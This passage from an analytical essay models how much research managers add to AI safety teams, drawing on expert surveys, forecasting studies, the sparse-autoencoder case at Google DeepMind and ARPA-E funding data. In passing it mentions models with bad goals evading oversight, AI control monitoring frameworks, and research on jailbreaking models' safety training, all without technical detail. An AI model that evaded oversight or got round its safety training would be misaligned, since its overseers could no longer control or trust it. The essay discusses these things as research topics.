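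A manager would do far more for a lead with no judgement at all, because going from r = 0 to r = 0.5 is worth the full 28% at σ = 1. But such a lead may be no better at recognising good advice than at recognising good agendas.

### A manager or another researcher

Many people who could manage a research team could also join it as researchers. Take someone who would be exactly as productive as the team's existing members. As a researcher, they bring the team's value to (n + 1)tv. As a manager who only affects throughput, they bring it to n(1 + g)tv. Managing is better when n(1 + g) > n + 1, or

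g > 1/n.

A manager of four researchers has to raise everyone's output by more than 25% to add more than an extra researcher would. The threshold falls to 12.5% with eight researchers and 5% with twenty. A research manager at GovAI, with about 15 fellows, would need about 7%. Whittlestone imagines a manager who raises the output of ten researchers by 15%, which is above the 10% threshold. But if the next candidate would have achieved 10%, the better manager adds only 5% and would do more good as an extra researcher, provided that somebody would pay for one.

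If the manager also improves hiring or the choice of agenda, the condition becomes (1 + h)(1 + g)R > 1 + 1/n, where R now counts only the improvement on what the lead would have chosen. Modest gains can together meet this condition. In a team of eight, an 8% rise in throughput and a 4.4% better choice give a combined gain of 12.7%, just above the 12.5% required. A manager who only raised r from 0.4 to 0.5 would need a team of at least 23 at σ = 1, or 16 at σ = 2.

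*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012), the best-known measurement of what bosses add, used data on nearly 24,000 workers in routine service jobs who changed bosses several times a year. Replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output about as much as adding one worker to a nine-person team. For n = 9, the gap between a bad boss and a good one is therefore about 1/n of the team's output.

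That finding compares bosses with each other, not with having no boss. For the second comparison, Lazear and colleagues estimate that the average boss is worth about 1.75 workers. They assume that a boss at the 10th percentile is as productive as a worker at the 90th, because people only get and keep the job if they are more productive in it than they would be as workers. They note that the estimate is consistent with bosses' pay, which is 1.5 to 2 times that of workers. But the assumption already implies that nearly every boss beats the 1/n condition, so the estimate isn't evidence that they do. It is also unclear whether AI safety organisations, many of them only a few years old, weed out weak managers in the same way.

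A boss also has less attention to give each worker as the team grows. Lazear and colleagues estimate that doubling the team cuts the boss's effect on each worker by about a fifth. Doubling the team also halves the 1/n bar, so larger teams still have more use for a manager. A better agenda, however, helps each member of a team of twenty as much as it would each member of a team of four.

If the person's own research would be worth s times as much as a typical colleague's, they have to raise the team's output by s/n to justify giving it up. A star researcher with s = 3 in a team of eight would have to raise output by 37.5%. For a project manager from a bank, s is near zero, so almost any improvement would be enough.

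An employer with one salary to spend can't use the candidate's lower bar, because the alternative to hiring the project manager is hiring another researcher. The employer's bar is still 1/n, and falls only if good researchers aren't available or the team couldn't supervise another one, so that an extra researcher would add much less than the existing ones do. Managers and researchers may also cost different amounts, so 1/n is only a rough guide to hiring.

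### Authority, harm and the choice of team

A manager with excellent judgement but no say over the agenda has an R of 1. If the lead takes the manager's pick a quarter of the time and otherwise goes ahead as before, the gain falls to a quarter, from 4% to 1% at σ = 1. Most research managers lack decision rights, which weakens the argument that they matter because agendas differ so much. Even if σ is 2 or more, a research manager needs to judge accurately which agenda is better and have enough influence to change the team's course.

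But managers do choose an agenda when they choose a job. At σ = 1, the same 25% rise in throughput is worth 2.7 times as much on an agenda one standard deviation above the median as on a median one. A manager with five job offers who chooses among the teams' agendas with r = 0.5 would multiply the expected value of their work by 1.67. Few managers could increase their throughput gains by two thirds by getting better at managing. The 1.67 overstates the advantage if someone equally good would have taken the job on the best team anyway.

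In *Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers*, Kwa (2022) multiplies much larger factors. His imaginary donor, Ana, buys socks for her well-paid colleagues, but she could do 40 times as much good by giving them to a local homeless person, and ten times more than that by giving them to the poorest people in the world. When factors are that large, missing one loses nearly all of the possible good. The factors in this model are mostly between 1.04 and 2, so a manager who raises throughput without changing the agenda still captures a good part of the possible gain.

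A manager who raises the throughput of a harmful team increases the harm it does. Some safety research may speed up dangerous AI capabilities or give people false confidence in a system, in which case v is negative. If such a team would have done 10 units of harm in a year, a manager who raises its throughput by 25% increases the total to 12.5. The lognormal assumption excludes this case because it gives every agenda a positive value.

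Allowing for harm also removes the upper limit on R. Suppose one agenda is worth 3 and the other −1. A random pick is worth 1 on average and the right pick is worth 3, so R is 3, which is impossible with two options under the lognormal model. The more likely an agenda is to do harm, the more judgement is worth compared with throughput.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the team chooses an agenda once, using what it knows at the start, but real teams learn as they go. Suppose a team with two years to spend runs a three-month pilot of each of two agendas, and this raises r from 0.5 to 0.7. At σ = 1, R rises from 1.28 to 1.38, but only 18 of the 24 months go to the chosen agenda. If the pilots themselves are worth as much as average research, the team's total output is worth almost exactly what it would have been without them. If a manager helps the team run each pilot in six weeks,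 the total is about 4% higher. Working faster early in a project can therefore improve the choice of agenda, an effect the model leaves out because it treats g and R as separate.

The model also leaves out the option to stop a project early. If a method has failed four months into a two-year project, the team can save the other twenty months, but only if someone notices and says so. The option to stop makes risky agendas more attractive, since the team can drop the failures and keep the successes. If a manager is good at getting projects reviewed honestly, this omission probably makes the model understate their value more than any of its other simplifications does.

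The model fits a funder less well than a team because it ignores diversification. It implies that all the money should go to the best-looking agenda. A funder that splits its money evenly between two agendas gets their average value, so it gains nothing over picking one at random. Splitting makes sense if the first researcher on an agenda achieves more than the tenth, or if the funder wants protection against being badly wrong. In either case, the funder's judgement is worth less than R implies.

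Finally, the model assumes constant returns, so a team that produces 25% more research does 25% more good. If the fifth paper on an agenda matters less than the first, g overstates the value of throughput. Diminishing returns would also reduce the value of the extra paper that another researcher would have written, so they would affect the 1/n condition less than they would affect the comparison between throughput and choice.

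## How much research agendas differ, and who can tell

In the model, the value of choosing between agendas depends on how much they differ in value and how accurately people can judge those differences. Nobody has measured either for AI safety. The case that agendas differ widely rests mostly on argument. The evidence on accuracy is better, and comes from surveys of experts and a few experiments on predicting which research will succeed.

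### Why agendas might differ a great deal

In most sciences, a few papers receive a large share of the citations. Citations are only a rough measure of value, but the value of research is probably not spread much more evenly. In AI safety, it also varies because researchers disagree about what they are trying to prevent.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call alignment: making AI systems do their tasks reliably, stopping them from worsening social problems such as inequality, and preventing them from taking control away from humans. Work towards one aim can set back another. Reducing hallucinations (confident false statements by language models) makes a model more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation. But someone who worries mainly about takeover may object, because the same work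 makes models more competent, and a competent model with bad goals is better at evading oversight. Good work on hallucinations could therefore have positive or negative value, depending on which danger is real.

Some people in the field take the possibility of harm seriously. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR AI, summarises 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said in his interview that the field's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, although all three were founded partly out of concern about safety. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, counted research as negative if it makes AI systems more powerful without helping anyone understand or control them.

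Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, came closest to estimating how much agendas differ. He said that most of what people in the field do seems worse "by like 3 times" than what they would do if they understood the situation better. That would be a very large gain from better choices, and the model produces a gain that large only if there are many agendas to choose from or some are harmful. But he was speaking in an interview, about activities of every kind, not just research agendas.

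### Why they might differ less

An agenda can be very valuable as a whole even if one more team would add little to it. Suppose n researchers on an agenda produce value proportional to V × ln(n), where V measures how promising the agenda is. The next researcher then adds value roughly proportional to V/n. If one agenda is four times as promising as another and has four times as many researchers, the next researcher would add about the same value to either.

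When researchers can tell which agendas are better, they tend to move towards them, which evens out the value of joining each one. The differences that remain are mostly ones nobody could see, so they can't help someone choose. This levelling is probably incomplete in AI safety, where many small organisations form around one founder's ideas and funders prefer a few established directions. It also applies less to a whole team than to one researcher, since a team of ten can make up most of the people working on a small agenda.

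Uncertainty about threat models also narrows the differences in expected value between agendas. One agenda might be worth 10 if the main danger is takeover and 1 if it isn't, while another is worth 1 if the main danger is takeover and 10 if it isn't. To someone who thinks the two cases equally likely, both agendas are worth 5.5. To someone who is 80% confident that the main danger is takeover, they are worth 8.2 and 2.8, a ratio of nearly three. So two people who agree on every technical fact can disagree about how much the choice of agenda matters, and the more confident one will see a bigger difference.

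*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they can't. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. So some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, and experts who learned them might disagree less.

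Results also carry over between agendas. Gleave favours research on robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attempts to fool a system. Most proposals for having one AI system supervise another fail if the supervisor is easy to fool, so a good result on robustness would help several agendas. Skills and software carry over as well, and a researcher who spends a year on a failed method usually ends it better at running experiments, so less is lost when a choice turns out to be bad.

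### A wide spread in hindsight

Suppose there are ten agendas, and after five years one proves to be worth 100 and the others 1 each. In hindsight, the best agenda was a hundred times as good as any other. If nobody could have told them apart at the start, each had an expected value of 10.9, and a team might as well have picked one at random. Skewed citation counts are evidence of how much agendas differ in hindsight, but a manager choosing one needs to know how much their expected values differ at the start.

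If a research lead could have ruled out five of the failures but not told the other five agendas apart, a random pick from those five would have been worth 20.8, nearly twice as much. Hindsight also tends to exaggerate how much agendas differed at the start, because an early success attracts people and money, and some of what those people achieve would have happened on another agenda if they had joined it instead.

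### What experts disagree about

The most popular research direction in FAR AI's interviews was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Six people favoured it and two opposed it. Four favoured testing models from the outside for dangerous behaviour, and four wanted work that would help governments regulate AI.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought it would be hard to succeed without interpretability, because he saw no other way to be sure that a model wasn't deceiving its developers. Cotra thought that testing from the outside could get "up to 85%" of what the field needs, while interpretability had "no traction". Both are well informed, and they differed greatly on where the field should put its staff.

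The counts are weak evidence. The interviewer recorded who raised a view, so people who didn't mention it may still have agreed with it. The interviewer also chose people partly for diversity of opinion. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential older organisation that several interviewees criticised.

For a larger survey, *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area they knew, respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements: that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score out of 25.

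Average scores ran from 4.67, for the mathematics of how neural networks learn, to 21.25, for forecasting what abilities larger models will have. The survey is weak evidence about σ, the spread in value between agendas, because raters using a scale that stops at 5 couldn't record that one area was fifty times as important as another. Treating the scores as values would give a σ of only about 0.3, which would mean that the choice of agenda hardly matters. The averages are also uncertain, since each area had about five raters and the top one had three or four. One respondent worried that work on the top-ranked area could speed up AI capabilities enough to cancel its benefits.

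The survey is more informative about disagreement. The table gives the variance of the ratings, averaged over the two statements. Ratings picked at random would have a variance of about 2.

| Research area | Variance | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities in models | 0.29 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | 7–8 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 0.47 | 9 |
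| Datacentre security | 2.21 | 7 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability | 2.56 | 6–7 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.80 | 12 |

Experts agreed about measuring and monitoring AI systems but disagreed about several ways of making them safe. In the last two rows, some gave very high ratings and others very low ones, so their ratings differed more than randomly chosen ratings usually would. Respondents agreed that testing interpretability methods on real problems was worthwhile, but disagreed about the basic interpretability work of finding features and circuits inside models.

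The more experts disagree, the less accurate they can be on average. If two judges' ratings each correlate with the true values at r, and their errors are unrelated, their ratings correlate with each other at r². Judges who share some errors will correlate more strongly. So if experts' ratings correlate with each other at 0.25, their typical correlation with the true values can't be much above 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues do not report correlations between experts, and some of the variance in ratings must come from people reading a question differently. Still, if some experts rate an area 1 and others rate it 5, they can't all be good judges of it.

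Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research priorities that dozens of researchers from universities, AI companies and governments accept. Its editors revised the text over several rounds to keep to points of broad agreement. Such a document helps in deciding which priorities belong on the list, but a team that could pursue several of them still has to choose among them.

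### Can anyone predict which research will succeed?

Peer review is a partial test of how well experts can judge research. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same sample of papers. They disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers each time. For 2021, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, quote an agreement rate of 75.8%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 2021 rate is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, even though the committees were judging finished papers with results.

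The organisers of the 2014 experiment later compared review scores with citations. They found no relationship among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which came out elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Studies of biomedical grants in the United States are slightly more encouraging. Projects with better scores produce somewhat more papers and citations, but the scores are a poor guide to which of two highly rated proposals will do better. The grant studies probably understate what reviewers know, because nobody can observe what the rejected proposals would have produced.

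Wen and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, and asked which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks, without showing the results. The human comparison used 45 pairs on five topics in language processing. For each topic, five researchers judged every pair. About two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and they spent nine minutes on each prediction. Wen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers.

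The last column converts each result into judgement accuracy, using the formula from the model.

| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | about 0 |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% | 0.31 |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 45 | 64.4% | 0.44 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, all test pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | 0.75 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 0.41 |

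As a group, the experts did no better than chance. With only 45 pairs, however, the margin of error on their accuracy runs from about 34% to 64%, so an r of 0.4 is still possible. The paper calls these pairs a challenging subset, and the trained model also did worse on them than on the full set.

The second row isn't evidence that some individuals have good judgement, because the best expert on each topic was identified by looking at the answers. If five people judged nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average, which is more than the best experts managed.

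The experts also didn't agree with each other much. An individual's prediction matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the NeurIPS figure. But each person's own prediction counts towards the majority, so even five people guessing by coin toss would match their majority 69% of the time.

If the trained model predicted 77% of outcomes from descriptions alone, then most of the outcomes were not down to luck, and the experts missed information in the descriptions. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got almost the same figure, 77.1%, by training a much smaller model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, though they left out near-ties, which makes the task easier. Both models may have learned something about how researchers write up winning methods. Wen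 and colleagues tested for hundreds of such shortcuts and found little sign of them, but they say they can't rule them out. Their model's 21 correct answers out of 33 on the unpublished ideas, where such clues should be weakest, could be luck.

Choosing an agenda differs from these tasks. A research lead can spend weeks on the decision and talk to people who have tried something similar. Agendas may also differ more than two methods in the same paper do, which would make the differences easier to see. However, researchers get clear benchmark results within weeks and can learn from them, whereas nobody finds out within a few years whether an agenda reduced the risk from AI, so a lead who judges agendas badly may never discover it.

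An r of 0.1 to 0.4 seems a reasonable guess for a lead choosing between two serious agendas, though the evidence is consistent with almost any value below about 0.5. At a spread of 1, an r in that range makes the chosen agenda 6% to 22% better on average than a random one. If the peer review results apply here, a lead can probably do better when choosing between a serious agenda and a hopeless one.

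Organisations that want better judgement also have to identify who has it. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They also said that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. An interview provides much less evidence than a three-month project, so it is unlikely to reveal whether a candidate's r is 0.2 or 0.5.

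### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

When prediction is this unreliable, it may be better to try an idea. Researchers in the experiment took 103 hours to implement each unpublished idea, less than three weeks' work. An agenda takes much longer to test, and the people testing it have usually staked their reputations on it. A reversal at Google DeepMind in 2025 is one example.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will match something a person can recognise, such as a topic or an intention, so that they can read what the model is representing.

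Google DeepMind's interpretability team at one point listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. Members of the team had called the technique effective at finding interpretable features, and proposed a better version of it, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

Then the team tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. Linear probes also took little compute. Attempts at other practical tasks, including making a model forget specified knowledge, had failed too. The team lowered the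 priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the technique with simple baselines on a range of datasets and found no consistent advantage. It notes that earlier successes had each come from a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. Two of its authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on the Google DeepMind team, and the lead authors did the work as part of Nanda's MATS stream. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

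*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly "initially tricked" the MATS project's lead authors, who had wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed. The improvements vanished whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also suspect that reconstruction loss, which measures how closely an autoencoder reproduces its input, is a poor guide to whether it helps with practical tasks. If so, a team could improve its main metric for months without getting closer to anything useful.

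Linear probes are older than the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, so researchers could probably have made this comparison well before 2025. They had to ask what the technique was for, find the simplest alternative, and run both, none of which required exceptional taste. A manager with an ordinary r could ask what the technique is for in the first month of a project, without needing to know the answer. The respondents to the 2025 survey were sharply split over feature and circuit analysis, but they had already agreed that testing interpretability methods on real problems was worthwhile.

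The earlier work wasn't all wasted, because the team learned how well linear probes perform and kept its interpretability skills. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists other interpretability papers from Google DeepMind that year, including one by Nanda and colleagues that proposes a more pragmatic approach. The team dropped a method but kept the broader aim, which is a smaller change than moving to a different threat model and easier to make based on an experiment.

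The decision could still prove wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may be useful for tasks they did not test, and a later version might succeed where these failed. It is also hard to tell how typical this case is. Google DeepMind published its negative results, but teams that quietly drop an agenda, or continue with one they should have dropped, leave little trace.

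## Who chooses the research direction

Good judgement about research agendas only helps if the people who choose the agendas have it, or if someone who has it can persuade them. Choosing involves four decisions: which agendas to fund or host, whom to hire or admit, how to scope each project, and when to stop. Few organisations give all four decisions to one person, and many of their managers make none of them.

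The table shows who usually chooses the research direction. The rows for nonprofits are partly inference, because MATS's 2024 interviews were mainly about whom employers wanted to hire.

| Organisation | Agendas to fund or host | People to hire or admit | Scope of a project | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-led nonprofit | Founder | Founder | Founder and researcher | Founder, or funders by not renewing |
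| Growing nonprofit | Founder and other leaders | Leaders, with managers' help | Research lead, with a research manager's help | Leaders |
| Frontier company's safety team | Head of the team and research leads | Team leaders, within the company's headcount | Research leads and researchers | The team for its own research, executives for products |
| Fellowship | Programme leaders, on a programme manager's advice | Mentors, from applicants the programme has screened | Mentor and fellow, with a research manager's help | Mentor and fellow, or the programme by not inviting the mentor back |
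| Funding programme | Programme director or agency | Programme director or review panel | Applicant, in negotiation with the funder | Programme director or agency head |

### Which agendas to fund or host

In a small nonprofit, the founder has usually settled the agenda before hiring anyone. When yams and colleagues asked one interviewee whether the organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people have ideas that aren't. Even a famous thinker may be a poor fit if the organisation's leaders don't endorse that person's ideas.

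Even as they grew, several organisations in the 2024 interviews were leaving research vision to existing leaders and choosing managers for their collaborative skills. These managers may still influence the research agenda, but they weren't hired to choose it.

A safety team at a frontier company has to choose both its own research and the product changes it wants the company to make. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, talked mostly about products in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) His team only advises on launch decisions. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she recommends against the launch to the people above her. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them.

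Dragan used to be head of safety and now co-leads post-training, the stage that shapes how Gemini, Google's main AI model, behaves. Shah says this gives her a good deal of influence. A safety researcher's view probably has more influence when it is passed on by a manager who also helps build the product than by one who only runs the safety team.

Shah says that Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage others. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, so the team's choice of which changes to request matters a lot. He doesn't explain how the team picks its research projects, but he says it tries to prepare for problems that could arise in the next three months to five years, rather than solve every problem that superintelligence might bring. That horizon probably excludes some of the more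 theoretical agendas that others in the field favour.

People outside the company can also change its research direction. Shah first named Redwood Research's work on AI control when asked which external research had been most useful. AI control aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are trying to. His team had always planned to monitor its AI systems, but Redwood gave it a framework for testing how well monitoring works. He expects Google DeepMind to rely on arguments of this kind in the medium term to show that Gemini is safe. Redwood had no decision rights at Google, but it had published results that the people with those rights could use, which most research managers can't offer.

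Fellowships set their research direction mainly by choosing mentors, since each mentor brings an agenda. The job advertised in MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) is to run this selection three or four times a year, for a programme with about 300 fellows annually. MATS calls the choice of mentors "one of the most consequential decisions we make" and compares the job to grantmaking. The manager finds potential mentors, collects opinions from a selection committee and outside advisers, and proposes how many fellows each mentor and agenda should get. One question MATS gives as an example is whether an extra place should go to AI control or to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

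MATS's leaders have to approve the allocation, which limits the manager's authority. But whoever collects the evidence and writes the proposal strongly influences the result, especially if the leaders have little time to reconsider it. MATS lists excellent research judgement as an essential qualification, whereas the growing nonprofits in its 2024 interviews were willing to accept managers without it.

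### Programme directors as agenda setters

Some funders go further and let a programme director design the whole programme, as well as select its projects and manage them actively. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, call this the ARPA model, after the agency that the US defence department set up in 1958. The paper argues that the model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies. AI safety fits that description fairly well.

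Most of the data on how directors use this authority come from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of the agency. A director there pitches a programme to colleagues, sets technical targets and then invites proposals. The target for one early programme was electric vehicle batteries costing no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (National Academies, 2017) reports former directors saying that the worst response to a new pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

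Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used a similar approach for AI safety. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with a thesis by its programme director, David Dalrymple. He proposed that AI systems could have mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour, checked against a formal model of the world in which they act. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme and invited researchers to bid for parts of the work. Researchers who thought such guarantees were unattainable could decline to bid, but Dalrymple and the agency had already largely set the agenda.

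### Whom to hire or admit

The same growing organisations had the impression that people with research vision tend to be bad at compromise, but their hiring process could have created this impression even if the two were unrelated. Suppose anyone strong in either vision or collaboration can reach the final round for a senior post. Finalists without vision will all be good collaborators, while those with vision will include some poor ones. The employer will then see a negative correlation between the two traits among finalists that doesn't exist in the wider population.

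Someone who won't compromise may be difficult to work with, but another explanation, less flattering to employers, is that they may think the founder's agenda is wrong. The employers preferred people with some familiarity with AI safety to people with strong opinions on strategy, who might cooperate less readily with the current leadership. This saves a lot of arguing if the agenda is good, but it also means that an organisation with a bad agenda has turned away the people most likely to point that out.

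Shah says the greatest need of his team at Google DeepMind has shifted over the past year or two towards people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it". The team has plenty of ideas, he says, and finds it harder to implement them. He still values research taste, partly because someone has to build good tests of whether a safety measure works. His account suggests that his team is limited more by its capacity to implement ideas than by its choice of them. But a leader confident in the team's ideas would say this whether or not the ideas were good, so it is weak evidence that choosing better ones would add little.

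In fellowships, the programme screens applicants and mentors choose among them. In 2024, some MATS mentors interviewed more than 10% of their applicants and relied mainly on those interviews. So a programme manager who runs admissions has little say over which fellow joins which project but influences what kind of people enter the field. A test that rewards fast programming will admit more experimentalists and fewer theorists. Many fellows may stay with the kind of work they first learned, so admissions can unintentionally shift the field's agendas over several years.

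### Directors who overrode the reviewers

For a funder, selecting proposals is the equivalent of hiring. ARPA-E is useful to study because it asks outside experts to score every proposal and then lets the programme director ignore the scores. The director's recommendations go to the head of the agency, who nearly always accepts them.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records on 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. Each proposal had three reviews on average, and the agency selected 31% of the proposals. Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals in each programme by average score. If a director funded nine projects, any of them ranked outside the top nine counted as "promoted", meaning that it would have been rejected if selection had strictly followed the ranking.

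Of 165 finished projects, which had received $393 million, 55% were promoted, meaning that directors selected them even though their review scores fell below the cutoff. The figure would have been about 69% if the directors' choices had been unrelated to the scores. An extra point of average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking. Directors therefore favoured better-reviewed proposals, but much less than if they had been bound by the scores. The 55% somewhat exaggerates how often they rejected the reviewers' judgement, because it includes projects that missed the cutoff by only a fraction of a point.

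When two proposals had the same average score, directors were also more likely to fund the one with more disagreement among reviewers. A proposal with one enthusiastic reviewer did well even if another disliked it. The effect of disagreement lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, but a high top score still predicted selection.

Promoted projects did about as well as the others on short-term measures. After adjusting for the programme, the size of the award and the type of organisation, they were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, 2.6 points more likely to produce a patent application, and 3.1 points more likely to show commercial progress such as private investment. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide. For publications, the true difference could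 be anywhere from about 20 points worse to 9 points better. Projects with one very low score were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application, which is some evidence that the harshest reviewer had identified a real weakness.

The data can't show that the directors had good judgement. That would require comparing the projects they promoted with the ones they passed over to make room, and nobody knows how the rejected projects would have done. Among funded projects, Goldstein and Kearney also found no consistent relationship between review scores and outputs. If the scores are poor predictors of outputs, a director who promoted low-scoring proposals at random would have got much the same results.

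The study shows that directors with discretion used it, and chose a noticeably different set of projects from the one reviewers would have chosen. It found no sign that this greatly worsened short-term results, although a moderate effect is possible. Papers and patents are poor measures of whether ARPA-E is transforming the energy system, as the paper notes, and they would be worse measures of whether research had made AI safer. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

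### How to scope a project

A research manager with no authority to make decisions can help more once the agenda is set, because the researcher still has to choose a question, a method and a way to tell whether the method worked.

Shah's advice to outside researchers who want AI companies to use their work is mostly about scoping. He advises them to ask someone at the company whether a project would be useful before spending much time on it. He calls this a very simple step that surprisingly many people skip. He also suggests aiming for a solution to a problem or a way to measure one, trying the simplest method properly before inventing a fancier one, and checking how much computation and delay a solution would add. Companies probably won't adopt a slow step that has to run after a model finishes its answer but before the user sees it.

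He gives an example of research that failed in its aim. A year or two before the interview, researchers were publishing ways to jailbreak models (get round their safety training) and treating this as proof that companies couldn't align them. Google DeepMind didn't think its models were yet capable enough for misuse to be a serious danger, so it wasn't trying to stop jailbreaks. It now worries about misuse and would use research on defences.

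A research manager could have found this out with an email, and could make such a conversation a condition of starting a project. This takes persistence and a few contacts, but hardly any research taste. The requirement wouldn't suit every project. Shah says that research that only improves understanding is also worth doing, even though companies are unlikely to use it soon. If every fellow asked a company what to work on, companies would also gain more control over the agendas of people who are supposed to be independent of them.

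Funders can scope projects with more authority. ARPA-E negotiates milestones, objectives and a budget with each successful applicant before the project starts. This is easier in energy research than in AI safety. A battery team and its programme director can agree on a target cost per kilowatt-hour and check progress each quarter, but there is no agreed unit for how much an interpretability method reduces the risk of catastrophe.

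### When to stop

By law, ARPA-E's programme directors must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies. The head of the agency then decides. In practice, the programme director's view seems to determine the outcome. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes programme directors as able to end a stalled project quickly at their own discretion.

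Besides ending a project, staff can cut or extend its budget or timeline. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), an earlier peer-reviewed study of the agency's records, found that staff changed projects often, particularly their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money went on to produce fewer short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut.

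That pattern would appear if directors were good at spotting failures, but cutting a project can also make it fail. A team that learns its funding will end early may lose its best people and never write up its results. The comparison with projects of similar final size accounts for the effect of having less money, but not for the effect of learning that funding will end early.

Extensions seem to have outweighed cuts among the 165 finished projects in the 2024 paper. The projects were planned to last 2.2 years on average but lasted 2.7, and the average award grew by 11%, from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. The sample leaves out projects still running at the end of 2015, so the typical extension was probably longer. Managers seem to use much of their discretion to give projects more time, even where they have a legal duty to recommend ending failing ones. That may be right, since a late result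 can still be a good one.

Stopping projects too readily may also discourage exploratory research. The National Academies' report cites work by the economist Gustavo Manso, who distinguishes improving a known technology from exploring for a new one. Short-term targets and strict rules for ending failing projects work well for improvement, whereas exploration needs tolerance of early failure and a long horizon. If researchers expect a manager to end anything that looks bad after four months, they will propose projects that look good by then.

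In AI safety, the people who can stop a line of research are usually the ones who started it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its own work on sparse autoencoders after testing them. The team deserves credit for this, because most teams have no outsider who would force such a decision. A founder's agenda may continue until either the founder or the funders lose faith in it.

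Fellowships can end a research agenda more easily. MATS allocates places afresh for every cohort, so it can drop an agenda by not inviting the mentor back, and nobody has to abandon a project halfway. The mentor-selection manager will evaluate returning mentors using fellows' ratings, the mentors' engagement, and the fellows' later research and careers. This will identify bad mentors fairly well but is less likely to identify bad agendas, since a considerate mentor with a pointless agenda could still get excellent ratings and have fellows who publish steadily.

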